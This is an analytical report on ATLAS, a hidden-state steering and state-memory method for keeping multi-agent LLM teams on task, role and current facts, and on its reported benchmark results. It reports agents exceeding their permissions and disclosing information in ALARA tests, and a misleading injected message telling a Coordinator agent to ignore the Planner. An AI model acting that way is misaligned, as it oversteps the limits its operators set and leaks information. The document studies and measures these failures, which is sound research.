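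The ATLAS paper proves in two theorems that a correction either raises C or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the first three directions each have a share of 1/12 before the correction, and the fourth has 9/12. The correction enlarges the parts with high weights more than the parts with low weights. This moves the shares towards the high weights, and an average cannot fall when its shares move from lower numbers to higher ones.

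Theorem 2 states this for the correction that ATLAS actually makes. The square of each part grows by a factor of (1 + aλ)², which is larger for larger λ, so the growth factor and the weight can never have a negative covariance. Theorem 1 covers an idealised version in which the correction builds up smoothly from zero. In that version C rises at a rate of 2V, where

V(h) = hᵀ·K²·h / ‖h‖² − C(h)²

V is the variance of the weights, again counting each weight according to its share. In the example, V is 0.083, so the predicted rise is about 2 × 0.083 × 0.15 = 0.025. The actual rise is also 0.025.

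The variance is zero when h lies entirely along directions of equal weight. The correction may then lengthen h, but it does not change its direction, and C stays the same. In the extreme case, h has no component along any anchor, so K·h is zero and ATLAS adds nothing. ATLAS would therefore not help an agent whose hidden states no longer contained any trace of the task.

A hidden state is unlikely to lose its anchored part entirely, but the amount ATLAS adds always depends on how much of that part is left. ATLAS therefore pushes less on states that have drifted further, even though they need more correction. At the pilot's average alignment for coherent turns, 0.81, the added piece can be as long as 12% of the hidden state, compared with about 6% at the drifted average of 0.43.

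### Does a higher score mean better behaviour?

The theorems hold for any anchors. Even if the anchors were built from text unrelated to the task, every correction would raise C or leave it unchanged, because C measures closeness to whatever is in K. When Pramanik and colleagues tested this on EverMemBench, the team of agents scored 47.8 with random anchor directions and 44.4 with swapped role descriptions. Both scores were lower than the 52.1 it got with the correction switched off and everything else left in place. The benefit therefore has to come from the choice of anchors, and only tests of the agents' work can show whether that choice is good.

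C also doesn't depend on which way a hidden state points along a direction, because the formula squares each part. If the first number in the example were −1 instead of 1, C would again rise from 0.139 to 0.164, and the correction would turn −1 into −1.15. This could matter if some of the shared directions have meaningful opposite ends, such as "this agent may edit the record" at one end and "this agent may not" at the other. The correction would then push a drifted agent at the wrong end further in the wrong direction. Methods that add a fixed vector to the hidden state avoid this problem, because they push the same way wherever the state starts. Cosine similarity with a subspace is calculated from the length of a projection, which has no sign, so the pilot's alignment figures cannot show whether the correction ever pushes agents the wrong way.

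A direction that accurately detects a concept in a model's hidden state may still be poor at steering the model towards that concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for detecting and for steering, at equal side effects on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the direction that detected it best changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers. For sentiment, the best direction for detection steered about as well as the difference in averages.

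The gap between predicting errors and correcting them was wider in Nwadike and colleagues' experiments on a tiny 3-million-parameter model trained to solve number puzzles. Near the end of a solution, a probe could use the model's hidden states to predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering the model towards "right" did not reliably help. In one set of tests, the best setting corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

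Some edits to a model's hidden state do change what it works from. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters to keep a written record of a changing state. They then altered the hidden state behind one entry without changing the visible text. The model applied the next step to the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other.

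Two more ordinary tasks, translating into Spanish and changing verbs to the past tense, gave a different result. Shih and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state the model has when it does the task properly. This produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing the state at that layer and all the remaining layers. The steering that worked was 26 times as large as the natural difference between the original and replacement states in one model and 77 times as large in the other.

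ATLAS also makes small changes at one layer, which is a reason for caution. But Shih and colleagues changed a single token position, whereas ATLAS corrects every token of every message, and many small changes could have an effect that one does not. Belitsky and colleagues warn that steering at every token can build up until it damages the text. ATLAS caps each correction but not their combined effect over a long message.

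### Does ATLAS wait for an agent to drift?

The published ATLAS algorithm applies the correction to every token of every turn, without comparing C or the alignment with any threshold. Jha says in the University of Florida release that ATLAS does nothing to an agent that is still acting as a doctor, but Jha's phrase "continually reinforces" fits the algorithm much better. Pramanik and colleagues use an alignment threshold of 0.55 only to measure drift. The Monitor agent's alerts go to the Coordinator, which can order a new plan, but they do not affect the steering.

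The correction would lengthen a healthy agent's hidden state without turning it only if the whole state lay along directions of equal weight. Coherent turns don't meet that condition, since their alignment averaged 0.81. If all the anchored directions grew by the full 15%, a state at 0.81 would turn by about 3.7 degrees, slightly more than a drifted state at 0.43, which would turn by about 3.2 degrees.

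ATLAS also does not remove the race car driver. In the four-number example, the part that belongs to no anchor stays at 3 after the correction, and its share of the squared length falls from 75% to 72% only because the other parts have grown. This is probably sensible, because the directions outside the anchors hold much more than drift, including the grammar of the sentence and what the patient has just told the doctor. ATLAS has no anchor for race car drivers, so it cannot separate the unwanted part from the rest, and removing everything outside the anchors would wreck the text.

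The algorithm also has nothing that corresponds to the two scans or the smallest set of changes in Jha's comparison. It never subtracts one state from another, and it multiplies according to a fixed rule instead of searching for a minimum. The corrections are small because α and ξ are small.

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), is closer to what Jha describes. It is meant to keep a chatbot in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The method measures how far a hidden state points along a single "assistant" direction and compares this with a minimum taken from the model's typical behaviour. If the minimum is 2, it moves a state measuring 1.5 up by 0.5 along that direction and leaves a state measuring 2.3 unchanged.

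Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on tests of ability. But it had useful effects only when it ran at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another. ATLAS reportedly needs only one layer. Testing a version of ATLAS with a minimum like the one in capping would show whether correcting healthy turns does any good or harm.

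### How much can one correction do?

The formula limits how far a single correction can move a hidden state. For example, a state at the pilot's drifted average has an alignment of 0.43. If its length is 1 and every anchored direction grows by the full 15%, the anchored part grows from 0.43 to 0.49, while the rest stays at 0.90. The new alignment is 0.49 ÷ √(0.49² + 0.90²), or about 0.48.

Most directions would grow by less than 15%, because a direction gets the full increase only if all three anchors share it and its state importance is still 1. If the anchors shared no directions, each direction would grow by at most 5%, and alignment would rise from 0.43 to about 0.45.

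The starting point makes little difference. Stretching some directions by up to 15% and leaving others unchanged can turn a vector by at most 4 degrees, which can raise a cosine similarity by at most 0.07. These limits follow from the published formula, though Pramanik and colleagues do not work them out. The pilot reported a gain of 0.31 over the prompt-only team.

The corrections might add up over many tokens, but they cannot do so directly at the layer where Pramanik and colleagues take their readings. ATLAS changes a hidden state after layer 18 has produced it. When the model processes later tokens, it draws on the corrected states of earlier ones only in the layers above 18, so the correction does not directly affect the layer 18 reading for the next token. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of edit, which changed stored values in layers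 30 to 35 and left those already computed in layers 0 to 29 unchanged.

The remaining route is through the text. A corrected state may lead the model to choose a different word, which passes through the first 18 layers like any other when the model reads it in later rounds. An agent that keeps writing about its task will have a more on-task record to read, so its later hidden states should be closer to the anchors. If ATLAS works, it should work this way. An ATLAS team also has a managed memory and other safeguards that the prompt-only team lacks, and these affect the text too.

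Better text may still not be enough to explain a gain of 0.31. If half the prompt-only team's turns had drifted, as the audit of the pilot suggests, its average alignment would be 0.62, halfway between 0.81 for coherent turns and 0.43 for drifted ones. Preventing all drift would raise the average to 0.81, a gain of 0.19. If corrections also had their largest direct effect, raising coherent turns from 0.81 to 0.85, the gain would be 0.23. A gain of 0.31 would be possible if much more than half of the turns had drifted, or if the figure covers only turns that drifted without ATLAS.

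Changes in the state anchor might account for some of the rest. After each turn, ATLAS can add a direction to this anchor from what the agent has just written, so similar hidden states will later count as aligned even if the agent's behaviour hasn't improved. But the state anchor is only one of three, so even if its alignment rose from the drifted average of 0.44 to a perfect 1, the average over all three would rise by only 0.19.

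Pramanik and colleagues do not explain the difference between what one correction can do and the 0.31 they report. They do not say whether they read the hidden states before or after the correction, or which turns the average covers. They also give no alignment figure for ATLAS with the correction switched off, which would show how much of the gain comes from steering and how much from the memory, the role instructions and the Monitor.

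## How does ATLAS keep up when the facts change?

During an episode (one run of a team on one job), ATLAS updates only the state anchor and keeps the task and role anchors fixed. For example, if a client cuts a conference budget from $50,000 to $30,000 at turn 35, one of the team's shared facts changes, but the objective and the Planner's role stay the same. Fixed anchors also protect against drift. If a doctor agent's role anchor were updated from the agent's own messages, and the agent began to act like a race car driver, the anchor would drift with it.

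The client might also change the objective. Pramanik and colleagues write that the task anchor stays fixed, but they list a component that "re-projects" it after the objective changes. Their published algorithm has no such step, and they do not explain how ATLAS would detect the change.

An ATLAS team has two records of the facts. The written store holds entries such as "budget: $30,000", which only the Memory-Writer can change. The state memory holds directions in hidden-state space, each with a number for its importance, and contains no text. The first directions come from a description of the starting facts, and all later ones come from the agents' hidden states as they write.

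### The update after each turn

After an agent finishes its message, ATLAS goes through five steps:

1. It multiplies the importance of every stored direction by 0.95.
2. It averages the steered hidden states of all the tokens in the message.
3. It removes the part of this average that lies along the stored directions. The novelty score ν is the squared length of what remains, divided by the squared length of the whole average.
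4. If ν is above 0.10, it adds the direction of the remainder to the memory with an importance of 1. Otherwise it treats the message as a restatement and adds nothing.
5. If the memory now has more than 30 directions, it drops the least important one.

For example, hidden states might have three numbers, with the first two already covered by the memory. If a message's average is (6, 3, 2), its squared length is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49, of which 4 lies outside the memory. ν is then 4/49, or about 0.08, so ATLAS adds nothing. If the average is (6, 2, 3), ν is 9/49, or about 0.18, so ATLAS adds the direction (0, 0, 1), which omits the 6 and the 2 because the memory already covers them.

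Each new direction comes from a whole message, which may mention several facts or none. If the Coordinator announces the new budget in 10 tokens of a 200-token message, those tokens make up 5% of the average. Later tokens also carry some information about the budget, so it probably influences the average by more than that. Still, ν measures how unusual the whole message is, so a change of subject could raise it more than a change to one figure.

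The mixed team adds a complication because each model needs its own state memory. The Memory-Writer runs on Qwen2.5-7B and the Planner on Qwen3-8B, so the Planner cannot use the direction produced when the Memory-Writer records the cut. The Planner's state memory would pick up the cut only if an agent on Qwen3-8B wrote about it or ATLAS also ran other agents' messages through that model. The published steps do not include running other agents' messages through it.

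### How far can one addition shift the kernel?

Adding a direction m with importance β0 adds the matrix wS·β0·m·mᵀ to the anchor kernel K, where wS is the weight of the state anchor. According to Theorem 3 in the ATLAS paper, no eigenvalue of K can rise by more than wS·β0, and the sum of the eigenvalues rises by exactly that amount. With wS = 1/3 and β0 = 1, the limit is 1/3.

The proof uses Weyl's inequality, under which adding a matrix like this one moves each eigenvalue by at most the added matrix's largest eigenvalue. If m is at right angles to everything in K, it becomes a new eigenvector with a weight of 1/3 and the others don't change. If m coincides with a direction that only the task anchor contains, that direction's weight rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

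A shift of 1/3 is large when weights normally run from 0 to 1. After a single message, a new direction can count as much as one from the client's original task description. The theorem limits the size of the change, but the limit is the same whether the budget is correct or mistaken.

The kernel cannot grow without limit, however many directions ATLAS adds. Even if ATLAS added one after every turn, the importances would be 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on for 30 terms, totaling about 15.7. This supports Pramanik and colleagues' statement that the kernel stays stable over several hundred turns.

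### How quickly do facts fade?

After n updates, a direction that started with an importance of 1 has an importance of 0.95ⁿ, provided that ATLAS has not dropped it.

| Turns since ATLAS added the direction | Importance left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 45 | 0.10 |

In the conference example, suppose each fact has its own direction, the starting facts begin with an importance of 1, and the memory has room for everything. By the time the Planner writes at turn 47, ATLAS has reduced the importance of the $50,000 direction 46 times, to 0.09. It added the $30,000 direction after turn 35 and has reduced its importance 11 times, to 0.57. The new budget therefore has six times the weight of the old one.

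That advantage comes entirely from the 35 turns between the two figures. Decay multiplies the importance of both by the same number, so their ratio never changes afterwards. If the client had cut the budget at turn 5, the old figure would have kept 77% of the new one's weight as long as both stayed in memory. This follows from the published rule, although Pramanik and colleagues do not discuss it.

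A higher weight also helps little if the Planner's hidden state reflects only the old budget. Steering would strengthen the old figure by about 0.5% but would not strengthen the new one.

Facts that are still true lose importance just as fast. If the conference date has not changed since the start, its direction also has an importance of 0.09 at turn 47. Repeating the date doesn't stop this decline, because while its direction is in the memory, step 3 removes it from the average before ATLAS looks for anything new. A date that the agents mention in every message can therefore have less weight than a passing remark from the previous turn. The date can return to full importance only after ATLAS has dropped its direction from the memory.

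Other designs treat repetition as a sign that a fact matters. In *FadeMem* (2026), a memory becomes stronger each time the agent uses it, and important memories fade more slowly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes forgetting by age, by frequency of use and by importance, and ATLAS uses only the first.

When a fact changes, replacing the old version usually works better than giving it less weight as it ages. In the *StaleBench* tests, a method that overwrote the old value returned the current one 97% of the time, compared with 78% for a memory search that gave less weight to older statements. But overwriting works only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same fact. When later statements shortened the names of people and teams, overwriting returned the current value 17% of the time and weighting by age did so 42% of the time.

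In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how an old value affects a model's answers when it stays beside its correction. They gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the new fact appeared with three unrelated statements, but only 33 when the old version took the place of one of those three. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 88%. Many of the old values were true in the real world and the new ones invented, so the models' general knowledge may have favoured the old ones, which would not happen with a budget.

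These experiments used written memories, and ATLAS also has one. Its Memory-Writer can replace $50,000 with $30,000 in that store, but in the published algorithm this does not remove the old entry's direction from the state memory or add one for the new entry.

Pramanik and colleagues also tried other decay rates on EverMemBench. With a factor of 0.90, which halves an item's importance in about 7 turns, the score fell from 54.1 to 52.7. With 0.98, which halves it in about 34 turns, the score was 54.3, a difference well within normal variation. Slower decay did no visible harm, which suggests that something other than the default rate protects the team from old facts. Taking in new information may matter more. Freezing the state memory lowered the score, and ATLAS helped a simulated robot most when news of a moved object arrived late.

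### Which turns count as new?

The novelty score is ν = 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between a message's average hidden state and the stored directions. For ν to be 0.10 or less, c must be at least √0.90, or about 0.95.

Few turns in the pilot study seem to have come close to this. Coherent turns had an average similarity of 0.79 with the state anchor, which gives a ν of 0.38. Steering happens before the measurement, but it could raise the similarity only to about 0.83, for a ν of 0.31. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, a typical coherent turn has a ν three times the threshold, so ATLAS would add a direction for it even if it contained no new fact.

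If nearly every turn adds a direction, the memory fills up within 30 turns and then drops an old direction each time it adds a new one. From then on, it covers only the last 30 turns, with the most weight on the latest. The directions from the original description of the facts would be gone by about turn 30 if they started with an importance of 1 or less. The conference date would be lost too, although it is still correct and the conversation can run to 200 turns.

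This calculation assumes that the pilot's figures also apply to the update. The pilot compared each turn's hidden state with the state anchor, but the update compares an average of steered states with a growing memory. As the memory gains directions, a later message is more likely to match one of them, so additions should become less frequent.

Averaging could also make messages look more alike than they are. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each hidden state as the sum of a part common to all text and a part of its own. Averaging n states keeps the common part and shrinks the rest by a factor of √n, which is about 14 for a 200-token message, so long messages have high cosine similarity whatever they are about. The common part can be very large. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven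 Failures* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states in several models.

If Qwen3-8B behaved like those models, ATLAS could have the opposite fault and dismiss a message about a new budget as a restatement. The pilot gives some reason to doubt this. ATLAS builds its anchors without subtracting what all texts share, so a large shared part should appear in the state anchor and give every turn a high score, but drifted turns averaged only 0.44.

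Pramanik and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 (similarities of about 0.97 and 0.92). ATLAS scored 53.0 and 53.8 on EverMemBench, compared with 54.1 at the default. The threshold would have to be about 0.38, far above this range, for ATLAS to treat the average coherent turn as a restatement. The paper doesn't report how often ATLAS added a direction, which would show directly whether the memory records changed facts or holds recent messages.

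### Can a drifted turn enter the memory?

The update does not check whether a message is correct. If the Planner writes a plan around the old $50,000 budget at turn 47, ATLAS averages the hidden states behind that plan like any others. A drifted turn is more likely than a coherent one to pass the novelty test. At the pilot's average similarity of 0.44, a drifted turn has a ν of 0.81, eight times the threshold. Raising the threshold would not solve this, because it would exclude coherent turns first.

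ATLAS gives the newly added direction an importance of 1, at least as high as anything else in the state memory. In a team that runs on one model, the algorithm appears to keep a single state memory for all the agents, so the Planner's error could slightly affect how the others are steered. Jha says in the University of Florida release that ATLAS corrects drift before the next message so that other agents do not build on the mistake. If the correction fails, the mistake could reach them through the shared state memory as well as through messages.

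Several features limit the damage. A direction that only the state anchor contains grows by at most 5% in each correction, and this maximum halves after 14 turns. ATLAS drops the direction after about 30 further additions. As with the conference date, repeating the error does not restore its importance. The fixed task and role anchors also keep pulling the agent towards the original assignment.

Errors in written memories can last much longer. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory and found that 80% were still there at the end of the dialogue. These errors raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records supported the right answer. An ATLAS team has such a record if its written store is correct.

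An error can also return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule shapes an agent's work on a task, and the agent then draws the same rule from its record of that task. Something similar could happen in ATLAS if a stored direction influenced later messages and those messages added related directions. The small size of each correction makes this less likely, but Pramanik and colleagues did not test for it.

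Being selective about what goes into memory helps. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of storing an agent's past work. When each entry was strictly checked, the agent started behind one with an error-free memory but gradually caught up. With looser rules, it fell further behind.

ATLAS could leave this checking to the Monitor and wait for its result before updating the state memory. Alternatively, it could rebuild the state anchor from the written store whenever the Memory-Writer changes an entry. The $50,000 would then disappear from the anchor immediately, and the conference date would keep its full weight. This would still depend on the Memory-Writer recording the facts correctly.

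Pramanik and colleagues did not test either option, or the effect of putting a drifted turn in the state memory. In their closest experiment, they put contradictions into the anchor descriptions, which lowered the EverMemBench score from 54.1 to 46.5. That is below the 52.1 they got without steering, though one bad message among 30 directions would probably do less harm.

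## How well did teams of agents do with ATLAS?

In the main comparison by Pramanik and colleagues, a team of twelve agents scored 54.1% on a memory test with ATLAS and 49.3% with the best of eight other methods. ATLAS led by a similar margin on a second memory test, and also led on smaller tests of tool use, permissions and robot control. But the memory tests seem to differ from their published versions, so their scores can only be compared with one another.

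### The three teams

All three teams use the roles described earlier but run on different models.

- The ten-agent team runs entirely on Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for any one token.
- The twelve-agent team runs on Qwen3-8B. Its two extra agents are the Tool-Executor and the Safety-Checker.
- The mixed team has the same twelve roles on six models. For example, Phi-4 writes the answers and Gemma 2 checks them.

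The first two teams differ in both size and model, so a difference between their scores could come from either.

Every method had the same limits on tokens and turns, and every memory search returned ten entries. Pramanik and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) and averaged the results.

### What the two memory tests measure

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EverMemBench, a set of 2,400 questions about a simulated year of group chats among 170 fictional employees working on five projects. In one example, a colleague writes that a customer will sign today for a 25% discount and asks for the contract immediately. A bad answer drafts the contract without pointing out that a discount of that size needs approval first.

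The questions are of three kinds. Fine-grained recall questions are about a specific fact, such as how many days a task took. Memory awareness questions require the system to apply something from the chats to a new situation, as in the discount example. Profile understanding questions require it to answer as a particular employee would, given that person's style, skills and job.

The employees are characters in the chats, separate from the agents that answer the questions. Drift therefore affects a team's score only by changing the answers.

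*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an assistant keeps up with changes in a user's life. One simulated user holds a monthly bridge gathering and asks how to keep it fresh. The best suggestion depends on how many guests come and how old they are. Younger adults had joined the group, but the assistant was working from stale state, a memory that most guests were over 50. It suggested rotating partners among experienced players, when the right answer was to pair experienced players with younger ones.

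The simulated user replies to what the assistant says, so two assistants have different conversations. AMemGym also sorts wrong answers by cause, using the assistant's answers to questions about each relevant fact. If the assistant knows all the facts and still answers wrongly, Cheng and colleagues count a utilization failure. Otherwise they check what it believed around the time the user revealed the fact. If it was already wrong then, it failed to write the fact to memory, and if it was right then but wrong later, it failed to read the fact back.

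### Results on the memory tests

These are the scores of the twelve-agent team on Qwen3-8B. The first row is the exception, since it has only one agent.

| Method | What it provides | EverMemBench (%) | AMemGym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Agent | One agent with the whole token budget | 36.6 | 40.7 |
| Prompt-Only | The team, with written instructions only | 41.3 | 45.9 |
| Struct-Role | A declared role in every message | 44.0 | 48.3 |
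| ActAdd | Steering of three agents with added vectors | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| SEA | Another steering method, on the same three agents | 46.3 | 50.9 |
| RAG-Mem | A searchable shared memory and regular summaries | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| A-MEM | Memory notes that agents link and revise | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| MemoryArena-Agent | Lasting memory entries that agents update as they work | 49.3 | 55.4 |
| ATLAS | Steering of all agents, state memory and role instructions | 54.1 | 60.1 |

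ATLAS beat MemoryArena-Agent by 4.8 points on EverMemBench, or about 115 more correct answers out of 2,400. The gap is about six times the standard deviation between runs (0.8 points). ATLAS also led with the other two teams. With the ten-agent team, it scored 52.2 against 47.5 on EverMemBench and 57.6 against 52.8 on AMemGym. With the mixed team, it scored 49.2 against 45.0 on EverMemBench and 54.5 against 50.4 on AMemGym.

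ATLAS's lead did not shrink with a larger model. When Pramanik and colleagues ran the twelve-agent team on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ATLAS scored 61.0 on EverMemBench, compared with 56.2 for MemoryArena-Agent and 55.3 for A-MEM. Moving MemoryArena-Agent from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion-parameter one raised its score by 6.9 points, so adding ATLAS to the small model gave about 70% of the benefit of switching to a model nine times the size.

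These figures are for the whole ATLAS system. The twelve-agent team still scored 52.1 on EverMemBench with the hidden-state correction switched off, which means that much of its lead over the other methods did not come from that correction.

The gains were similar for all three groups of questions, between 4.7 and 4.9 points. Pramanik and colleagues suggest that profile understanding improved because the Memory-Writer stuck to its role and kept better records of people. That may be true, but gains this similar aren't evidence for any particular mechanism.

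Scores for narrower question types would be more informative. EverMemBench has nine types, and *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that a group score can mix simple retrieval with reasoning, rule-following and personal style. The 268 "update" questions, which ask for the current version of a rule that has changed, are the closest to a test of stale state. The ATLAS paper gives only the group scores, so it is unclear how much ATLAS helped with the update questions.

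Larger teams did better, with diminishing returns. ATLAS scored 46.7 with three agents, 50.7 with five, 53.2 with ten and 54.1 with twelve. The paper also lists a score of 36.6 for ATLAS with one agent, but the scores for every group of questions are identical to the Single-Agent baseline's. Either ATLAS made no difference to a single agent or, as seems more likely, Pramanik and colleagues reused the baseline's figures. If they did, they have not published a test of ATLAS on one agent.

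### Why did one kind of failure increase?

On AMemGym, ATLAS reduced write and read failures but slightly increased utilization failures.

| Twelve-agent team on AMemGym | A-MEM | MemoryArena-Agent | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.8% | 55.4% | 60.1% |
| Write failures | 16.7% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| Read failures | 14.1% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Utilization failures | 15.4% | 16.2% | 17.9% |

Pramanik and colleagues explain that ATLAS stores and retrieves more facts, which leaves the Executor with more to put together, and the numbers support this. The four figures in each column add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of the same questions, although the paper describes accuracy as a share of episodes and failures as shares of turns. A question can end in a utilization failure only if the team has the facts it needs. With ATLAS, the team had them for 78.0% of questions (60.1 +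 17.9) and answered 23% of those wrongly. The same error rate was 23% for MemoryArena-Agent and 22% for A-MEM.

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, utilization failures rose only because more questions reached the point where one could occur. Cheng and colleagues saw the reverse in their own tests. As conversations grew longer, assistants lost more facts, and utilization failures fell slightly because more questions had already failed in other ways.

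The calculation also shows that ATLAS did not make the team better at using facts it already had. This is surprising because a correction to the hidden states should help most with that. Perhaps the extra facts that ATLAS saved were needed for harder questions, which could hide an improvement. But the observed gain came from recording and retrieving facts, and a better memory system could produce that without steering.

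### Tools, permissions and robots

ToolACE, one of the three smaller tests, measures whether agents can carry out a series of function calls, which are requests to outside software such as a flight search. Pramanik and colleagues used 500 dialogues that each required two to six calls, and a single mistake failed the whole dialogue. On Qwen3-8B, ATLAS completed 61.2% of the dialogues, and A-MEM, the best of the other methods, completed 54.3%. ATLAS also did better on individual calls, with the right function and structure in 88.2% of them, compared with 83.9%, and the right argument values in 75.8%, compared with 70.2%.

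Pramanik and colleagues credit the improvement to the Tool-Executor, the Memory-Writer and the Verifier, but also state that all the teams they compared had the same roles. So having these agents can't explain the difference, though the agents may have done their jobs better under ATLAS.

ALARA tests whether agents stay within their permissions. Its 115 tasks include file operations, web searches and delegation between agents, and each agent should see only the information it needs. The main alternative to ATLAS was ALARA-Scoped, which specifies in advance what information and tools each agent may use.

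| ALARA | ALARA-Scoped | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Turns that used information or tools outside the agent's permissions | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| Turns that disclosed information they should not have | 12.1% | 9.1% |

The difference in completed tasks is only about six. With 115 tasks, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from the choice of tasks alone, so this part of the result is weak. The violation rates are probably more reliable because they are based on turns, which far outnumber tasks. Even with ATLAS, an agent exceeded its permissions in about one in 15 turns.

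LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as placing an object somewhere. Pramanik and colleagues used ten of the tasks and had a team of ten agents control the arm. One agent reads camera images, another tracks where things are, and only the Actuator can move the arm. Each combination of method and models had 50 attempts at each task with each of three seeds, or 1,500 attempts per combination.

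They also disturbed episodes partway through, in three ways. For role drift, they sent a message telling the Coordinator to act directly or ignore the Planner. For stale state, they moved an object, for example by 15 centimetres, after the Planner had settled on a plan. For task drift, they replaced the instruction with a new one.

The best results came from a team combining Qwen3-8B with a larger model that reads images:

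| Successful attempts | A-MEM | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| Misleading message to the Coordinator | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Object moved after planning | 24.1% | 39.7% |
| Instruction replaced | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| All disturbances | 39.6% | 51.7% |

Teams built from other models showed similar gains, of 4.6 points without a disturbance and 10.7 to 11.5 points with one. The robot results are the clearest sign that ATLAS helps with the problems it was designed for, because its advantage more than doubled when there was a disturbance, although the disturbed robot still failed almost half the time. They are also an easier test of drift than a long conversation would be, because a sudden disturbance gives the agents a definite event to notice and gradual drift may not.

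### Did the agents keep to their roles?

Pramanik and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether agents stayed within their assigned authority during EverMemBench. With ATLAS, the twelve-agent team had a role consistency of 93.5%, which was 9.7 points above the strongest baseline in the paper's table, SEA at 83.8%. The paper's text gives the strongest baseline as 82.0%, which would make the lead 11.5 points, but that is MemoryArena-Agent's score, and three other methods scored higher in the table. ATLAS had similar leads over SEA in the ten-agent team (91.7% against 81.3%) and the mixed team (89.1% against 78.6%).

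GPT-4o, which judged whether agents stayed in their roles, agreed with two human annotators on 88.5% of 200 turns. It disagreed with them more often than it judged ATLAS agents to have left their roles, so the exact figure of 93.5% is uncertain. The comparison between methods is more reliable, provided that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of mistakes with each.

The team also used the latest version of a fact in 81.2% of the turns that depended on one, compared with 72.4% for MemoryArena-Agent. It scored 0.87 on a measure of how well accuracy recovers in the ten turns after a change of objective, compared with 0.77 for MemoryArena-Agent.

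Pramanik and colleagues report that ATLAS also cut "drift area", which measures how long a team's coherence stays below 0.55, from 0.21 to 0.11. This measure has the same problem as the alignment figures in the pilot study. Role consistency is better evidence because GPT-4o judged the agents' behaviour.

### Are these the published versions of the tests?

The ATLAS paper describes EverMemBench as conversations of 50 to 200 turns, but Hu and colleagues report more than 10,000 turns for each of its five projects. *RippleMem* (2026), a paper on another memory method, gives the same total of 51,023 turns. An average project has about 845,000 tokens, whereas an ATLAS team processed about 97,000 per episode. The agents therefore can't have read a project's full history in one episode, although a search index might have covered it.

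The scoring also differs. Hu and colleagues use a language model to judge recall answers and use multiple choice for everything else. Pramanik and colleagues say they used the official scripts, but describe exact matching for recall and a GPT-4o judge for the other two groups.

These differences may explain some odd scores. Llama 4 Scout averaged 26.5% on the three types of recall question when Hu and colleagues gave it the complete chats, and 55.9% when they gave it only the messages that contained the evidence. In the ATLAS paper, a single agent on the same model scored 41.2% on recall and the ATLAS team scored 59.4%, more than the model averaged when given only the evidence messages. The team could have done better by checking its reasoning, but Pramanik and colleagues may also have used shorter excerpts or easier questions.

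On memory awareness, however, Llama 4 Scout scored 57.4% with the complete chats, higher than the ATLAS team's 51.3%. The multiple-choice format might explain this, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

The AMemGym scores raise similar doubts. Cheng and colleagues measured 33.1% for Qwen3-235B, but Pramanik and colleagues report 40.7% for a single agent running Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family with about a thirtieth of the parameters. A-MEM scored 37.8% with GPT-4.1-mini in the original tests and 53.8% in the ATLAS paper.

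These comparisons, which neither group makes, mean that 54.1% and 60.1% are not comparable with published results for other systems. They do not undermine the ranking within the ATLAS paper, where every method apparently took the same version of each test.

### Were the other methods at their best?

Pramanik and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods themselves, because most were not designed for teams of ten or twelve agents with strict roles. But developers usually know their own method best, and an adaptation can lose whatever made the original work. The paper is also unclear about tuning. It describes choosing the number of retrieved entries and the interval between summaries separately for RAG-Mem and A-MEM, yet lists the same values, 10 entries and 20 turns, for every method.

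The ATLAS comparisons leave out some strong competitors, including the memory systems MemOS and Mem0. MemOS had the highest average of the four memory systems that Hu and colleagues tested, with each of three models. On AMemGym, Mem0 scored 43.0% and A-MEM 37.8% with the same model. Beating A-MEM and MemoryArena-Agent therefore does not show that ATLAS is the best available method for these tasks.

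The comparison with other steering methods is the least fair, because Pramanik and colleagues applied ActAdd and SEA only to the Coordinator, Executor and Monitor, while ATLAS steers every agent. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show which steering rule is better. A fair test would apply all three rules to the same agents, with the same memory and instructions.

Three seeds are enough to rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause of a five-point lead, but they provide little evidence about whether the lead would hold with other tasks or differently written roles. On AMemGym, each seed produces a different conversation. On EverMemBench, the chats are fixed and the models always output the most likely token, and the paper doesn't explain what varied between runs.

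### Would the gains carry over to real work?

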